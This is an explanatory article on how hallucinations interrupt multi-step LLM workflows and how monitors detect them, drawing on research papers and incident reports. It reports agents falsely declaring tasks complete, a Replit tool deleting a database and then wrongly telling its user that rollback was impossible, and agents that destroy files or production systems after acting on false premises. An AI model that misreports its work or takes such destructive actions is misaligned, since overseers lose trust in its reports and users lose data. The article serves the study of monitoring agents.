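# Hallucinations that interrupt multi-step LLM workflows, and how workflow-level monitoring catches them

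## What is a multi-step LLM workflow, and what counts as a hallucination inside one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Many uses involve a single question and answer. In a multi-step LLM workflow, ordinary software links a series of steps, an LLM carries out at least some of them, and later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. For example, a shop might handle refund requests with four model calls. The first reads a customer's email and extracts the order number, the second looks up the order in a database, the third compares the purchase with the refund policy, and the fourth issues the payment and writes a reply.

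Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that nothing supports. A person reading a single answer may notice this, but in a workflow the output usually goes to another step. If the first call in the refund example invents an order number, the lookup may return an error and stop the chain, or the model may keep repeating the same lookup. Worse, the number may belong to somebody else's order, and the shop then refunds the wrong person and emails a confirmation. Engineers build workflow-level monitors to catch such errors. These are components outside the working model that track the task's state and history across steps and can raise an alarm.

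### The parts of a workflow

A step has up to three parts. The model writes a *thought*, its reasoning about what to do next, and then an *action*, usually a request to an outside tool. The *observation* is what the tool returns. This pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a paper on prompting models to mix written reasoning with actions. In ReAct, a thought changes nothing outside the model, so it produces no observation.

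A tool call, the model's request to a tool, is text that gives a function's name and arguments in an agreed format. Ordinary software reads this text, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model will read next. The model writes the thought and the action, but the observation comes from outside the model, which makes it possible to check one part of a step against another.

A run, or trajectory, is the ordered record of all the steps in one execution. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues at IBM and Columbia University, 2026) represents each step as sₜ = (aₜ, τₜ, αₜ, ωₜ), where aₜ is the agent responsible, τₜ the thought, αₜ the action and ωₜ the observation. A run is then the sequence (s₁, …, s_N). An agent here is a language model with its own prompt, tools and assigned role. The paper's dataset, Trajel, contains 225 runs from AssetOpsBench, a simulated industrial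 maintenance setting with four specialist agents: one fetches sensor data, one models equipment state, one analyses time series and one handles work orders.

Workflows differ in who decides the order of steps. In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order in advance. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline of this kind that writes software by imitating a small company. A "product manager" agent turns the user's request into a requirements document, an "architect" turns that into a system design, a "project manager" distributes the tasks, "engineers" write the code and a "QA engineer" writes the tests. At the other extreme, an agent chooses each step based on what the last one returned. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between tasks split up beforehand and tasks split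 up along the way.

AssetOpsBench falls between a fixed pipeline and an agent that freely chooses its own steps. A coordinating component chooses which agents to call and in what order, and the only hard rule is that time-series analysis depends on sensor data. Someone building a monitor for a fixed pipeline already has a list of the expected steps, but for a freer agent they have to work out the right sequence from the task.

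A handoff is the point where one step's output passes to the next step or agent. Hong and colleagues compared unconstrained handoffs to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player. In their system, MetaGPT, each agent must hand over a document in a set format instead of chatting, and it starts work only once it has received all the documents it depends on.

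Finally, the workflow state is what is true at a given moment of the task, including the data gathered, the actions done and the steps remaining. The agent cannot observe this state directly, so in the formal model that Lin and colleagues use, it maintains a "belief state" and updates it from each observation. In the refund example, the payments database holds the authoritative state, which is the record outside the model of whether the refund went through. The agent's version is the text it has accumulated so far. A hallucination can make the agent's version differ from the authoritative state, and the agent will then keep working from the wrong version.

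### When is a step a hallucination?

The usual definition of a hallucination in a single answer depends on whether the answer is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and its opening example is a request for a particular researcher's birthday, to which any date would look plausible. Lin and colleagues report that hallucinations are commonly divided into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input.

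These definitions fit steps badly. "Issue refund for order 4471" is an instruction to a piece of software, neither true nor false, and yet there may be nothing in the run to justify it. Badave and colleagues therefore ask what the step had to go on. Write gₜ for the content that the model generates at step t, either the thought or the action. The step contains a hallucination if

gₜ ⊭ Eₜ  or  gₜ ⊭ K  or  gₜ ⊭ role(aₜ).

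Eₜ is the evidence, meaning the observations from all earlier steps. K is the task specification, with its goals and constraints, and role(aₜ) is the agent's mandate. The symbol ⊭ means "is not consistent with". To be consistent with a source, gₜ must contain only entities, values and claims that appear in the source or follow from it, and it must satisfy the source's constraints.

Two consequences are easy to miss. Only observations count as evidence, so an invented figure gains no warrant when a second agent copies it from the first. And the test concerns warrant, not luck. An agent that guesses a sensor reading and happens to get it right has still hallucinated, while an agent that faithfully repeats the output of a broken sensor has not. (Badave and colleagues set the broken sensor aside by assuming that tools return faithful observations, an assumption that real deployments can't always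 make.)

Read literally, the condition would also classify much harmless planning as hallucination, since "I should inspect the file first" does not follow from any earlier observation. Applying it takes some judgement, and the human reviewers behind Trajel spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run.

The third clause also arguably stretches the word "hallucination". A sensor-data agent that correctly diagnoses a failing pump has made nothing up, but the definition counts its diagnosis as a hallucination if diagnosis is another agent's job. The clause can be defended on practical grounds, because later steps rely on the diagnosis having come from the agent with the tools and data to make it.

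### Five types

Badave and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the step violates.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What a checker must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim contradicts the actual data | The agent identifies 32 °C and outputs 52 °C | The step and the true data |
| Referential | The step refers to an entity or result absent from every earlier step | An agent schedules a repair "based on the forecast above", and no step ran a forecast | The history of the run |
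| Logical | The conclusion does not follow from its premises, even if these are correct | Every reading is within limits, and the agent concludes that the pump is overheating | The history of the run, where the premises are |
| Procedural | The agent skips, reorders or fabricates a required step, or claims to have completed one that never ran | The agent declares success with subtasks still open | The history and the prescribed workflow |
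| Scope | The agent acts or makes claims outside its role | The sensor-data agent issues a work order | The history, the workflow and each agent's role |

The wrong temperature and the early declaration of success come from Badave and colleagues; the other examples are illustrations. The last column matters most for monitoring. A checker that is given only one step and the right data can catch the wrong temperature, but it can't detect the missing forecast because the repair request looks sensible on its own.

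The types overlap, and 48.7% of the hallucinated runs in Trajel contained more than one. Their boundaries are also less firm than the table suggests. Badave and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, to label the same runs as the human reviewers. Their instructions to the judge define two of the types differently. In those instructions, a scope hallucination means answering a different question or changing the target of the task, and a referential hallucination means naming something that does not exist. An agent that cites a reading from a real sensor that no step queried commits a referential hallucination under the formal definition but not under the judge's, so counts of these two types should be read with some caution.

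Lin and colleagues propose an alternative set of five types, based on where in the agent the error arises: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication. These types help a designer identify which module to repair, but they are harder to apply when monitoring from the log alone, since the same false sentence might come from a misread observation or a faulty memory.

### Chiller 6

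In one run from Trajel, the user asks whether there were anomalies in the condenser water flow of Chiller 6, a cooling machine at a site named MAIN, in the week of 27 April 2020. The run has four steps.

1. The sensor-data agent downloads the chiller's history for 27 April to 3 May. The tool returns the location of a saved file.
2. The same agent lists the contents of the file, to make sure that the water-flow channel is there. It is.
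3. The time-series agent calls the anomaly-detection tool on that channel. The observation is an empty string: no anomalies, no all-clear and no error message.
4. The summarising agent's thought is that it will summarise the findings "based on the results". Its final answer is yes, there were anomalies in Chiller 6's condenser water flow that week.

The workflow ran without crashing. The first two steps are sound, and the third makes a reasonable call to the right tool with the right file. Badave and colleagues label the fourth step a procedural hallucination, because it treats the analysis as complete without a valid result, and a factual one, because it asserts a finding that no tool produced. The procedural label applies even if the water flow really was abnormal that week, since the answer would then be correct only by chance.

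The answer also has the form the user expected. It correctly names the machine, the quantity, the week and the site, so a reader who saw only the question and the answer would find nothing odd. The evidence against it is the empty observation one step earlier. This is an example of false success, in which an agent presents a task as done when the record shows otherwise.

### What does not count

The tool failure in step 3 was not a hallucination. If the summarising agent had written that anomaly detection returned no output, the user would still have had no answer, but the run would have contained no hallucination. Badave and colleagues told their reviewers not to treat an agent's failure as hallucination without clear evidence of fabrication. An agent is not hallucinating if it correctly reports a limitation, or if it runs out of data but its reasoning stays consistent with the data it has.

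Poor tool choice, such as picking the slower or cruder of two available tools, doesn't count as a hallucination either, but calling a tool that doesn't exist does. Repetition alone doesn't count, nor does a mistake that the agent later corrects.

These distinctions are hard to apply. The LLM judge sometimes labelled a tool failure as a factual hallucination when the agent had only passed on the error, and it often labelled plain repetition as hallucination. The human reviewers had most trouble with runs in which the agent began with correct reasoning, used the wrong tool halfway through and reached the right result by coincidence. The distinctions are still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A tool call that timed out may only need a retry, while a fabricated result adds false information that later steps may already have used.

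### Where the concern came from

Two papers from 2023 introduced early terms for the problem. In August, Hong and colleagues blamed the trouble that multi-agent systems had with complex tasks on "cascading hallucinations caused by naively chaining LLMs". Their system, MetaGPT, addressed this partly by using set document formats. In its first versions, the review stage had also missed errors in the code, which they attributed to hallucination by the reviewing model. They therefore had the engineer agent run its code against tests, whose results the model cannot write itself, and try again up to three times after a failure.

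A few months earlier, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, had looked at what a model does after its own mistake. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, each too hard to settle in a single word. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always opened with "yes" or "no" regardless, were often wrong, and then justified the answer. Asked about 9677, which is prime, GPT-4 replied that it was not and offered 13 × 745 as the factorisation. (That product is 9685.)

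Zhang and colleagues then put each false justification to the same model in a fresh session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. They hypothesised that training teaches a model to stay consistent with its earlier text, so a wrong first word leads it to defend the wrong answer. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced the error rate, but when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, it nearly always supported it with claims that it could recognise as false in isolation. Both models are long out of date, and the experiment concerned single answers, but the set-up resembles a small workflow because an early output stays in the text and all later output has to continue from it.

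### How often do current models guess?

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but many of the best still answer when they should decline. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tracks this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

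Hallucination rates differ widely between leading models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for its sibling Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's next models.

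These rates measure a model's tendency to fill a gap instead of reporting it, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so a rate of 11% on the remaining 42% means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of the whole test. The rates do not carry over directly to workflows, where a step usually has documents and tool results to draw on and need not rely on recall. However, an empty observation in a workflow is also a gap, and the summarising agent in the Chiller 6 run filled it instead of reporting it.

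How developers score their models may be part of the cause. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the test that grading with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the labs that train them, for attempting every question.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a monitor watches 100 runs, of which 10 go wrong. It raises an alarm on 8 of the bad runs and on 18 of the 90 good ones. *Recall* is the share of bad runs that it catches, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good runs that it flags, 18 out of 90, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, 8 out of 26, or 31%.

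Precision depends heavily on how common bad runs are, which matters when reading published results. With 50 bad runs and 50 good ones, the same monitor would catch 40 of the bad runs and wrongly flag 10 of the good ones, raising its precision to 80%. In Trajel, human reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of 224 runs. The LLM judge flagged 141 of those and 36 of the other 71, which gives a recall of 92%, a precision of 80% and a false alarm rate of 51%. In a deployment where one run in twenty went wrong, a judge with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of about 9%.

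Many detectors output a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator sets the threshold above which a run is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bad run and a good run, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because the AUROC covers every threshold, a detector can have a good AUROC and still flag too many good runs at the threshold needed to catch a useful share of bad ones.

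## In what ways does a hallucination interrupt a workflow, and how often does it happen?

The calculations above classified each run only as good or bad. Bad runs end in different ways, and only some produce an error that ordinary software can catch.

In the refund workflow, an invented order number could stop the chain, start a loop of identical lookups or send the money to the wrong person. If the lookup finds no such order, the model may also tell the customer that the purchase never happened and close the case. And if the payment system rejects the refund, the last step may still email the customer that the money is on its way.

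This gives five forms of interruption, in a slightly loose sense of the word. In some of them every step keeps running, but in all five the workflow stops doing its intended task.

| Form | How it comes about | What it leaves in the log | Does ordinary software notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | The model calls a tool that does not exist, or writes a call in the wrong format | An error message or a crash at that step | Yes |
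| Loop without progress | The model repeats an action whose result it already has | Identical calls with identical results | Only when the run hits a limit on steps, time or money |
| Giving up early | The model wrongly treats the remaining work as impossible or unnecessary | A short run with steps missing, and no failed attempt at them | No |
| Continuing on a false premise | Later steps rely on something that never happened | A failed, empty or missing result, then steps that assume success | Rarely, and often too late |
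| Declaring completion falsely | The final message reports work that nobody did | A confident closing message, and no matching change in the authoritative state | No |

### Which forms raise an error?

A hard stop is the easiest interruption to deal with. Most systems expect tool calls in a strict format such as JSON, a notation for structured data, and the software that runs the tools can't execute a call that names an unlisted function or leaves a bracket unclosed. Depending on the developer's design, the system then either aborts the run or returns the error to the model as an observation. If the model receives the error, it may correct the call, or it may keep sending the same broken call in a loop.

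A correctly written call can still contain an invented value. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), notes that SeeAct, an agent that fills in web forms, hallucinates screen coordinates for small buttons. A click at invented coordinates is still a valid click, so the browser may not report an error if it lands on nothing or on the wrong button.

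Loops arise because the model chooses each action based on the text accumulated so far, and in many systems nothing else tracks which steps are finished. If the latest observation is the same as the previous one, that text barely changes, so the model is likely to choose the same action again. Every call may succeed, so no error appears until the run hits a limit. If there is no limit, the loop eventually shows up as higher charges. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from production deployments, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets.

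An agent that gives up early is harder to catch because its final message often reads like an honest report of a limitation, and an honest report would not be a hallucination. To tell the two apart, someone has to search the run for a failed attempt.

When an agent continues on a false premise, the log may well contain an error or an empty result, but that entry comes before the damage, and the later steps run normally. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a mild case in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

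False completion leaves the least evidence. The Chiller 6 run left only one empty observation. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that failed runs often finish without any hard error signal.

### Three incidents

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was experimenting with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent misinterpreted a failed command to create a folder and proceeded as if the folder existed. It then tried to move Gupta's files there, which overwrote all but one of them. This probably happened because some systems treat a move to a non-existent folder as a rename, so each file in turn took the same name and replaced the previous one. Attempts to undo the moves reportedly failed.

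This is a clear example of continuing on a false premise. The agent had evidence that a command had failed, but everything it did next required that command to have succeeded. The facts are not firmly established, however. The database presents the whole entry as reported and alleged, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* notes that Gupta has since deleted the original post.

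The same month, an AI coding tool made by Replit deleted a database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to ITPro, the tool then told Lemkin that its rollback feature could not restore databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the tool's account. In an unattended workflow, no one would have been there to overrule the false claim. The next step would have treated it as fact, and the workflow might have given up early on recovering the data.

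In a better-documented case from 2026, the developer Alexey Grigorev asked a coding agent to clean up duplicate resources, and it erased his live production system. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support and wrote about the episode. Fortune (2026) traces the cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

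The run again continued on a false premise, but the agent may not have hallucinated. If the setup gave it wrong information about which resources were live, and it acted consistently with that information, it resembles the agent from the previous section that accurately repeats a broken sensor's reading. Grigorev blamed himself for having "over-relied on the AI agent". He had let it both make and execute the changes, which removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

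All three cases reached the press because something valuable disappeared. They show that the mechanisms are real, but they can't show how often a run goes wrong, let alone how often one goes wrong without anyone noticing.

### How often do agents loop?

Loops are the easiest of the silent forms to count, because a program can compare each tool call with the one before it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) counted loops in seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5. Each model could read and write files and run Python code, and had at most ten turns per task. A run counted as a loop if it contained at least three identical tool calls in a row.

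Three of the four tasks were requests that the agent should have refused: changing a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child, inflating a profit figure by 15% to save jobs, and deleting a patient's record "just for fun". The fourth was a harmless request for the average profit in a small data file.

Yu and colleagues tested two versions of the set-up. In the first, the agent had to reflect on the ethics of the request before acting, and in the second, it wrote a brief plan and started straight away. Their published loop rates are for the second version, with one run per model and task. Agents looped in 9 of the 28 runs (32%): 5 of 14 on the waiting-list and profit tasks, 3 of 7 on the deletion task and 1 of 7 on the averaging task. GPT-4o looped on all three of the tasks it should have refused, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B never looped.

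In one run on the averaging task, looping was the only thing that went wrong. The agent worked out the correct average within its first few turns, but then kept running the same code, which reread the same file and returned the same number, until it had used up its turns.

The 32% figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary workflows. Yu and colleagues call their study pilot-scale, and three-quarters of the runs used requests that few businesses would build a workflow around. The data are also too thin to support their argument that loops are largely absent from simple tasks and become frequent in dilemmas, where competing objectives make control harder. One more loop on the averaging task would have raised its rate to 29%, close to the 36% for the two dilemmas. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and the experiment ran them at a temperature of zero. That setting makes a model pick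 the most likely next word nearly every time, which probably encourages exact repetition.

Counting runs of three identical calls misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls or changes one character each time. It also includes an agent that checks three times whether a slow job has finished, which may be sensible behavior.

### Is repetition a hallucination?

Yu and colleagues use "operational hallucination" for actions that fit the agent's reasoning but not the state of its environment or task. They concede that the term is "not a claim about false beliefs". Badave and colleagues don't count repetition alone as hallucination. It is hard to say what the averaging agent made up, because the file was real, the code worked and the number was right.

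It seems cleaner to speak of hallucination only when the agent's text misstates the run, for example when it writes that it has not yet calculated the average, and to call everything else a loop. The best argument for using the term more broadly is that an action can be unwarranted without containing anything false. Here, the agent had no reason to work out the average, because its own observations already contained it. But this broader use stretches the word to cover a plain failure to stop, which Yu and colleagues themselves blame mainly on the software around the model, because it has no mechanism for checking whether the task is finished.

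A monitor can often ignore the distinction because it has to halt the run either way. Yu and colleagues propose a supervisory layer that would halt the run. But the choice can greatly change the total when counting hallucinations.

### What goes wrong in 1,642 runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection of failures, drawn from 1,642 runs of seven systems in which several agents work together on programming, mathematics or general office-style tasks. In the paper's tests, these systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks.

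The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes, drawn from 150 runs that averaged more than 15,000 lines of text each. Six experts read the runs without a preset list of errors and noted whatever went wrong until new runs stopped revealing new kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled the same runs independently, five at a time, and rewrote the definitions after each round. Their final agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

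Several of these modes correspond, somewhat loosely, to the five forms of interruption.

| Form | Nearest failure modes in MAST | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | None | – |
| Loop without progress | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Giving up early | Ending the task prematurely | 6.2% |
| Continuing on a false premise | Proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
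| | Losing earlier context | 2.8% |
| Declaring completion falsely | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking it incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |

In a further 13.2% of failures, an agent's tool call does not match its reasoning. This mismatch could lead to any of the five forms, depending on what the call does.

These percentages must be shares of the recorded failures, because the figures for all 14 modes add up to 100%. Cemri and colleagues present them as the prevalence of each mode across the 1,642 runs. Repeated steps account for 15.7% of failures, but one run can contribute several failures, so the share of runs with repeated steps could be much higher or lower.

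The verification rows cover missing or poor checks, which are different from false claims. ChatDev, which imitates a software company much as MetaGPT does, produced a chess program that compiled and passed its review phases but was unusable. Nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, so the system could present unfinished work as finished.

Most of the failure-mode labels come from a language model, OpenAI's o1, which judged the full collection and was the only annotator for 1,432 of the runs. On a sample with human labels, it found 77% of the failures the experts had identified, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. This accuracy is good enough to rank the common modes, but small differences between them mean little. The mix of failures also varies by system. AppWorld often ended tasks prematurely, perhaps because it has no predefined workflow to show when a task is over.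 OpenManus tended to repeat steps.

### How much of this is hallucination?

MAST doesn't directly measure how often hallucination interrupts a workflow. Cemri and colleagues accept that some failures stem from model limits, including hallucination, but they deliberately left it out as a category because they wanted categories that a designer could act on. *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring multi-agent systems, links three MAST modes to hallucination: restarting a conversation with loss of context, drifting away from the task, and mismatches between reasoning and action. Together these make up 22.8% of the recorded failures. That figure isn't hallucination's share, though, because an agent can drift off task without fabricating anything, and failures outside these modes can involve hallucination too, since an agent that ends a task prematurely may have invented its reason for stopping.

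Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove these failures, and that system design matters more than people assume. They support this with two experiments on ChatDev that kept the underlying model the same. Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4%, and an added check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. The experiments show that design matters, but not how well a stronger model would have done without the changes. Most of the runs used GPT-4o or models of similar age.

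*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to successful as well as failed runs. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification therefore persists in newer models and is a fairly good sign of failure. Step repetition is a poor sign, since it appeared in 59% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 71% of its successful ones. A monitor that raised an alarm at every repeated step would flag most of those successful runs. The paper suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem.

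How common a failure is also depends on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition and conversation resets require a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent holds its own context. This seems too strong for repetition, since Yu and colleagues' looping agents each worked alone. But the argument is a good reason not to apply MAST's percentages to a system with a different design.

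Trajel still has the best figure for the share of runs that contain a hallucination, as opposed to the share of failures. It works out to 68% in a single simulated setting.

### What companies report

Surveys of companies cover real deployments, but they mostly measure whether people think they can detect hallucinations. Splunk, a Cisco-owned maker of monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff for a report published in October 2026. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* that 85% said visibility into AI hallucinations is important, and 58% said their organisation can effectively monitor for them.

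The 58% measures confidence and may be too high. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents in the same survey said they can't measure the quality of their agents' output. If everyone was asked both questions, at least 14% said they could monitor for hallucinations but couldn't measure output quality. About half also said their monitoring tools weren't built to monitor AI. Splunk sells such tools and benefits from a finding that companies need better ones, but this gives it no obvious reason to inflate the 58%.

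Another obstacle is that 38% of organisations have not clearly defined who should monitor AI. Pogorelec gives the hypothetical example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. The engineering team would see a performance problem, and the security team would see what looks like an attack.

*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, a survey by the communications company Sinch, reports that 74% of the enterprises surveyed had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by "hallucination or brand risk", a category that combines a cause with a consequence. In 16% of cases the company could not work out what had gone wrong. The withdrawal rate was higher, at 81%, among organisations with the most mature governance, most likely because they notice more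 problems. A company that installs a good monitor can therefore expect its count of hallucinations to rise at first.

One widely quotable figure seems to point the other way. ChatSee, an AI vendor, examined more than 10,000 failures at companies between 2023 and 2026 for a report called *The State of Enterprise AI Failures: 2026*. It attributed fewer than 10% of them to hallucination, according to Ellison (2026), in *Enterprise AI Failure Modes Have Shifted. Hallucinations Are No Longer the Problem*. The largest group, at 31.1%, consisted of breakdowns in resolution and escalation, such as a failure to pass a case to a human. (Ellison's byline is that of a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer, so the figures are best checked against ChatSee's own report before anyone relies on them.)

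The headline does not follow from the figures, even if they are accurate. Suppose an agent invents a confirmation number, closes a customer's case and never alerts a human. An analyst could file this under hallucination, execution or escalation. It is a hallucination by the definition used here, but analysts who classify cases by their final consequence will put many hallucinations in other categories. Ellison's own list of execution problems includes missing or corrupted data that "cascades into bad decisions", and an agent may well have fabricated some of that data at an earlier step.

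ChatSee counted only observed failures, so its sample probably under-represents silent ones, where hallucination does most of its damage. An escalation breakdown tends to get noticed because the customer comes back and complains, but a wrong figure in a plausible report may never reach anyone who would recognize the error.

Hallucination's share of failures can also fall while the number of hallucinations stays the same. A company might log 20 hallucinations and 80 other failures in one year, then give its agents more tools and log 20 hallucinations and 200 other failures in the next. Hallucination's share would drop from 20% to 9%. Something like this may have happened in ChatSee's data, since Ellison reports that failures of execution and action have risen 62% relative to the second quarter of 2024.

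By contrast, IT Brief New Zealand reports that another vendor, the software-testing company Testlio, found accuracy and hallucination problems to be a more immediate threat to businesses than bias, which accounted for about 2.3% of the bugs it identified. The findings may differ because Testlio's testers looked for mistakes in answers, while the other vendor's analysts studied how customer cases ended. Both vendors may be describing their own data correctly, but neither count shows how many hallucinations occur per thousand runs, including runs that nobody complained about, and someone running a workflow needs that number.

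## What happens to an error as later steps build on it?

How often runs fail depends on how often single steps fail and how later steps handle those failures. The simplest model ignores how later steps handle them. It assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, and that a single failed step ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, that is about 36%, so nearly two-thirds of runs fail.

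Repair makes a workflow much more likely to succeed. If later steps fix 80% of errors, the 5% error rate at each step effectively falls to 1%, and a 20-step workflow has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of finishing without lasting damage.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the run length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

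H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, H is about 14 steps when p is 0.95, 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. When accuracy is already high, a small improvement in per-step accuracy therefore allows much longer runs.

Toby Ord applied the same idea to time instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The tasks it completes 80% of the time are then about a third as long as those it completes half the time. A constant failure rate fitted the available data well, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

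That conclusion may also be premature, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 20% risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step, most runs on the risky tasks have already failed, and the average risk among the surviving runs is about 3%, although no task has become safer. Researchers need repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations.

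### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of independent steps more directly by having models repeat one simple step many times. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model gets a word, and it has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

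Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, presumably because the text had become long. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further. Much larger models handled the length well but still lost accuracy when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors *self-conditioning*. A model tends to continue its text in the same vein, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. The effect resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found within single answers in 2023.

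Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is good news for current workflows, most of which can use such models, but the experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A thinking model may therefore make no new mistakes and still carry an old one to the end of the run.

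In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how damage accumulates in realistic documents. They paired each editing task with its reverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, running ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a fresh session, so damage could carry over only through the documents.

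| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, if the first loss had compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

A score of 100 means that the document came back intact. The last column is a calculation from the first: it raises the share that survived one round trip to the tenth power. Every model in the table did better than this, so the damage accumulated more slowly than simple compounding predicts. One possible reason is that most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so some edits came around again and may have hit content that was already lost. (A similarity score is also not a probability of success, so the comparison is rough.)

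The three best models still lost a quarter of the content on average, though newer models have since replaced them. The more lasting lesson is that short tests poorly predict how models perform over long runs. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

### Do later steps repair what they receive?

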